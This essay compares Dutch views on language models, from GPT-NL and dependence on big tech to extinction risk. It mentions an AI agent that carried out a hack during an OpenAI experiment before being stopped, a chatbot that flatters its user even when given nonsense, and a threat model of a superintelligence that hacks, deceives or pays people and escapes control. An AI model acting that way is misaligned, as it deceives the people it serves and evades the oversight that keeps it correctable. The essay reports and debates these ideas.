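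The obvious objection is that GPT-NL, with a budget of 13.5 million euros, cannot keep pace with companies that spend billions. That budget is less than 1% of what the EU set aside for its AI factories. About 25 people work on the project, and the best models will have improved several times before the team can release a second version. Lokke Moerel, a Tilburg law professor who advised GPT-NL, said in the progress report that the Dutch are sometimes good at experimenting but reluctant to really invest.

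The objection is right if GPT-NL is meant to replace ChatGPT, but weaker against what its builders intend. Lensink said GPT-NL did not need to equal the world's best models immediately, but did need to be useful in practice. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* describes a model for structured tasks in sectors such as government, finance, healthcare and defence, not for casual conversation. For example, a ministry that wants to simplify confidential letters on its own computers does not need a model that can prove theorems.

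But it could use someone else's model for this. *Een model voor elk* (Hoeffnagel, 2026) describes a wide choice of open and European models for organisations that do not want to depend on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The strongest downloadable models now come from Chinese companies and are only months behind the best American ones. Once a Dutch hospital has downloaded the weights, it can run the model on its own servers without sending patient data to China, and the developer cannot switch the model off.

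This seriously challenges the case for GPT-NL, since much more capable free models already provide a good part of the independence it promises. They don't provide all of it, because the Chinese developers may stop publishing weights, which would leave the hospital with an ageing model. The hospital also usually can't inspect the training data, so it would have trouble finding out why the model gave slanted answers about, say, Taiwan.

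An event in 2026 showed the risk of depending on a company for access to language models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Customers who had built their work around those models had to use something else until Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

This supports the three researchers' call for alternatives, although their 2023 warning was mainly about the power of companies, and here a government made the decision. A downloaded model would have kept working, whether it was Dutch or Chinese. GPT-NL would have helped an office using Anthropic's models to summarise letters, but not one using them for difficult programming.

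Pooling money across Europe may be more realistic than each country building its own model. By early December 2026, the European collaboration OpenEuroLLM had released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and much of its training data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). Researchers can use this material to check how the model learned and to improve it. Prelude is much closer than GPT-NL to the open model that van den Bosch, Ferrari and van Dijck asked for.

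## How do his concerns differ from those of other Dutch commentators?

Van den Bosch shares most of his concerns with other Dutch commentators, but they rank them differently and disagree about how capable language models are. The biggest dispute is over whether people could lose control of AI altogether. The table gives the latest views found for six people. Some are old, and Piek Vossen's predate GPT-4.

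| Person | Main worry | What language models can do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antal van den Bosch (2021–2026) | False and racist training text, dependence on a few companies | Write powerful code, but without intentions | Open, public and less energy-hungry models |
| Piek Vossen (December 2022) | People no longer trusting anything online | Imitate text without understanding it | AI that exposes AI-written text |
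| Marc van Oostendorp (April 2024) | Control by large companies | Edit and summarise, sometimes better than he can | Open, public and less energy-hungry models |
| Bennie Mols (October 2025) | Energy use and illegally obtained text, though the benefits are far greater | Reason, imperfectly | People should learn to use them sensibly |
| Roel Dobbe (2023–2025) | Harm to workers, the environment and minority languages | Do more and more tasks very well, in ways nobody understands | Public standards and human control |
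| Otto Barten (2023–2025) | Human extinction | Come close to human level | A pause, later a conditional treaty |

### Are language models parrots?

Vossen, a professor of computational lexicology at VU Amsterdam, was unimpressed by ChatGPT. In de Jong's interview *Professor Piek Vossen* (2022), three weeks after the program's release, he called it a waste of time and "a kind of parrot" that had no idea what it was writing about. Yet he admitted that a generated text in his own field could fool him, and he worried that people might turn away from the internet if they felt they could no longer trust anything online.

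Vossen's other complaints were close to van den Bosch's. He said that ChatGPT was not open, needed a lot of computing power, and would be obsolete in five years because language would have changed. Olifant partly solves the last two problems, because it needs so little computation that a developer could easily retrain it on newer text. Unlike Vossen, who said he would "absolutely not" use ChatGPT, van den Bosch kept building language models.

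The same program astonished van Oostendorp, a linguist at Radboud University and the Meertens Institute, which van den Bosch used to direct. In *That's Why I Happily Write With My Chatbot* (van Oostendorp, 2024), he compares the program's arrival to the discovery of life on Mars. He has a chatbot act as a "very strict editor" of everything he writes, suggest exam questions, and draft emails that summarise reviewers' assessments of journal articles. He checks the results, partly because the chatbot praises him even when he gives it total nonsense.

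The emails show how much enthusiasm and caution can differ in practice. Three months earlier, van den Bosch had defended the Dutch Research Council's ban on using generative AI to assess grant proposals. That ban did not cover journals, so van Oostendorp broke no rule, but reviewers' reports on unpublished articles can be confidential too. Dutch experts are still strongly divided over the role of generative AI in science, according to a Rathenau Instituut report described in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* (Monterie, 2026).

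Van Oostendorp nevertheless wants almost the same policies as van den Bosch. He objects to chatbots' energy use, to their training on the work of unpaid writers and, most of all, to their control by large corporations. He proposes building "open and public" models and making them more efficient.

Bennie Mols, a science journalist, is the most optimistic of the six. In *Terwijl het Westen zich zorgen maakt over AI* (Mols, 2026), he interviewed Payal Arora, a Utrecht professor who studies technology in the global South. She described AI there as an everyday tool, which a shopkeeper in Kigali, for example, uses to write product information. Three months earlier, in "Toen de papegaai begon te denken" ("When the parrot began to think"), Mols had rejected Vossen's kind of comparison. He argued that models had acquired arithmetic, reasoning and programming by predicting tokens, although nobody had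 explicitly built those abilities in. He pointed out that two models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Mols's argument is stronger. A program that only repeated phrases could not solve new olympiad problems, and models have gone much further in mathematics since. But Vossen's fear about the internet is still reasonable, because a more capable model can also write more convincing falsehoods.

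Mols thinks people can manage most of the remaining errors, since correcting an imperfect answer is often quicker than searching for a perfect one. He recommends treating a model as a creative sparring partner, not as a source of facts. This works for someone who knows the subject. In 2021, however, Van den Bosch was concerned that many users cannot question these systems critically, and they are the least likely to notice what needs correcting.

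### Critics of the industry

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who helped build the AI Now Institute in New York, looks less at a model's output than at the industry and organisations around it. In a 2023 interview with Computable, he listed what he called the existing existential dangers of AI, including its environmental impact, the neglect and misuse of minority languages, and its use to influence elections. He also mentioned the low-paid workers, often in former colonies, who label data for AI companies and suffer psychological harm from the work. He seems to have kept to this view, as AlgoSoc lists a November 2025 article by him titled "De AI-industrie buit mens en aarde uit" ("The AI industry exploits people and the earth").

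Dobbe comes from system safety, the study of how accidents arise in complex systems such as aircraft. He argues that nobody can judge an AI system's safety without looking at how an organisation uses, manages and maintains it. His example of the harm that can result is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Better training text would do little to help a parent in that position if no official could overrule the computer. Van den Bosch's proposals for inspecting models do not cover this.

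José van Dijck, his co-author on inspection, has also addressed dependence on American technology outside AI. Dutch people use DigiD to log in to government services, and the company Solvinity runs its infrastructure. When an American company moved to take over Solvinity, a senior government privacy adviser warned that the US could gain information about everyone in the Netherlands and block access to the system, as reported in DutchNews' *Digid takeover by US firm is a security risk, top official says* (2026). The cabinet decided to extend Solvinity's contract anyway, according to NL Times' *Dutch cabinet extends DigiD contractor contract despite U.S. takeover concerns* (2026).

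The opinion piece *Hou DigiD uit Amerikaanse handen nu het nog kan* (2026) ("Keep DigiD out of American hands while it is still possible") followed within days. AlgoSoc lists it under van Dijck's name and an index of newspaper articles lists it under the former politician Pieter Omtzigt's, so they may have written it together. It concerns a more immediate dependence than the one van den Bosch has written about. People who lose access to a chatbot can usually try another, but DigiD has no equivalent they could use to file a tax return.

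Van den Bosch brings to this criticism the experience of building an alternative, Olifant. Dobbe wants hospitals and electricity grid operators to be able to develop their own tools, and Olifant gives an idea of what they would gain and lose with one kind of model. It is traceable and uses little electricity, but it predicts text much less well than current models. It also needs no low-paid workers to label data, but only because it stops at predicting the next token. To turn it into a useful chatbot, someone would probably have to write and judge thousands of example answers.

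### What does van den Bosch think about extinction?

In 2023, van den Bosch, Ferrari and van Dijck ended the abstract of *Observe, inspect, modify* by saying they wanted people to see AI systems as "negotiable objects" rather than "mysterious forces that pose existential risks for humanity".

The three were recommending a way of looking at AI, not estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A nuclear reactor has parts that inspectors can examine, and it can still melt down. Someone could accept everything they wrote about inspection and also believe that AI might cause human extinction. They did reject the idea that lawmakers are dealing with something beyond their control.

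Van den Bosch has since taken a clearer position, again in a joint text. In September 2026, he and ten others, including the computer scientist Felienne Hermans and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, signed a letter in the magazine Vrij Nederland. They were responding to Alexander Klöpping, a technology commentator who had talked on television on 10 September about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. The signatories called this breathless hype that took attention away from more important questions about AI. Van den Bosch signed as a professor and "AI developer". No statement on extinction by him alone has turned up, though the letter announced a book of his for October 2026, *Het geheim van de pratende machine* ("The secret of the talking machine").

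The signatories objected to a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction, for which they had found no justification. The figure probably came from Anthropic. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger presented this as his personal estimate, and the signatories were right that such a number sounds more exact than it is. But that doesn't make the true risk small, since nobody has a calculation that gives 0.1% either.

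They also argued that an AI agent always depends on ordinary infrastructure, such as a network connection, which people can monitor and shut off. This is their best point. In the incident Klöpping described, OpenAI stopped the experiment when it discovered what was happening, but the hack had already taken place. The argument works only if people notice in time and still control the computers the agent uses.

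Much of the rest of the letter is about language. The signatories wrote that an AI system cannot panic, because panic requires a body, and that it has no intention or soul. They may be right, and Klöpping's way of talking about AI could well mislead viewers. But a chess program wins without wanting anything, and the people most worried about extinction do not claim that AI would have to hate or fear us to cause it.

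### The case for putting extinction first

Otto Barten, a sustainable energy engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam after deciding that threats to humanity's survival were even more important than climate change, according to his OECD biography. He made his case in *TIME* in July 2023 with Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI.

Barten and Meindertsma start from an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AI research is intellectual work, so the system could help build a better one, which could build a better one still. They know of no scientifically established limit to this process. It could end in a superintelligence that outsmarts people as easily as people outsmart insects. Such a system would pursue whatever goal it had, even if its makers had chosen the goal badly or training had distorted it. It could hack computers,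 deceive people or pay them to help. Humanity might die out as a side effect, much as people have unintentionally exterminated many animals.

The case is strongest in its last step, which is that people usually learn to handle a technology through trial and error but might not get a second try with a superintelligence. Barten and Meindertsma add that developers cannot yet make even existing models reliably do what anyone wants. That combination can be alarming even to a reader who is unsure that AI will rapidly improve itself.

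They are less convincing on why people would lose. They compare a superintelligence to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose moves an opponent cannot predict but who will certainly win. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, replied that he could easily beat a top chess program if it started without its queen. Humans would start with an advantage too, because they control the power stations and data centres. Another reader answered that AI would have its own advantages in speed and knowledge.

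In 2023, the two wanted governments to ban the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. None did, and far stronger models are now in everyday use without having caused a catastrophe on that scale, so GPT-4 was evidently not the last safe level. Barten moved on to a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", which he proposed in November 2024, according to TIME's *Otto Barten*. He was still promoting it in a May 2025 podcast, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*.

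Others in the Netherlands now share some of his worry. HvA's *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* quotes Sam Bogerd and Daan Juijn, who argued in the newspaper NRC in 2025 that the government must prepare for superintelligent AI. After Coxon's resignation, the AI commentator Jarno Duursma admitted in EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026) that "even I" found the situation unnerving.

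Some of the people giving these warnings also know the technology very well. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In November he told a Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The complaint in *Vrij Nederland* that Klöpping lacks the right expertise does not apply to Christiano.

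### Does the warning distract from present harms?

In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023), Dobbe said that talk of superintelligence helps technology companies shift attention from current problems to possible future ones and so avoid regulation. The article also points out that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds Barten's organisation and has invested in Anthropic. But Barten and Meindertsma were asking governments to stop companies like Anthropic from training stronger models, which seems unlikely to serve Tallinn's interests as an investor.

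Meindertsma replied that people who worry about extinction also care about other dangers. A Dutch petition he helped launch in June 2023, which called on politicians to take control of AI, was some evidence for this. His first draft gave extinction a larger place, but he shifted the emphasis to prejudice, disinformation and privacy because more people would sign. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the Amsterdam research organisation Waag still refused to sign.

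Events in September 2026 do not fit Dobbe's explanation well. According to Bits of Freedom's *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), leading AI developers called for laws to slow development, while Presidents Trump and Xi dismissed the warnings as scaremongering. Companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for it, although they might prefer rules about future dangers to rules about their present conduct.

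Nadia Benaissa, who wrote that article, has a better objection. She writes that AI already kills people, in Gaza and Iran, and that the developers became alarmed only when they were at risk themselves. The EU's AI Act does not cover military use. Van den Bosch called AI weapons a very bad idea in 2021, but his later joint work on the Act is about inspecting general models, which would not bring military use under the Act.

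### Where they agree, and where they don't

Nearly all of these commentators want the companies that make AI to have less power. The technologist Bert Hubert opened a debate on AI and the arts on 6 September 2026, and an NRC headline he quotes in *Kunsten '92 praatje* (Hubert, 2026) reported a consensus there that Europe should depend less on American technology companies. In a radio discussion that month about the extinction warnings, the analyst Paul Verhagen called the lack of democratic control over technology the fundamental problem, according to NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?*.

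People on both sides also support outside inspection. Dobbe wants hospitals to be able to have their tools tested against standards not written by industry alone. Barten and Meindertsma would let development continue only after regulators were convinced that a model could not escape control, which they could hardly judge without access to the model.

But they would inspect different things. An inspector needs a model's training text to find out why it describes most doctors as men, but has to let the model try to break into other computers, in a secure environment, to find out whether it can. A regulator with 20 specialists would have to divide them between these jobs, and someone who expects a catastrophe within three years would assign few to studying how models describe doctors.

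They also disagree about openness. Van den Bosch and his co-authors want models that outsiders can replicate, while Barten and Meindertsma worry about open models because they are hard to control. This hardly matters for GPT-NL, which is too weak to pose the dangers Barten and Meindertsma fear, but it matters a great deal for the most capable models.

Van den Bosch's own research could make a pause harder to enforce. Barten and Meindertsma thought a pause was enforceable because only large companies and data centres, which governments can monitor, could train the leading models. Van den Bosch is looking for methods that need only ordinary processors. If one of them ever matched the leading models, far more people could train a powerful model without anyone noticing. The cheap, widely available AI he hopes for would be the hardest kind to stop with a pause, though Olifant is nowhere near matching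 the leading models.
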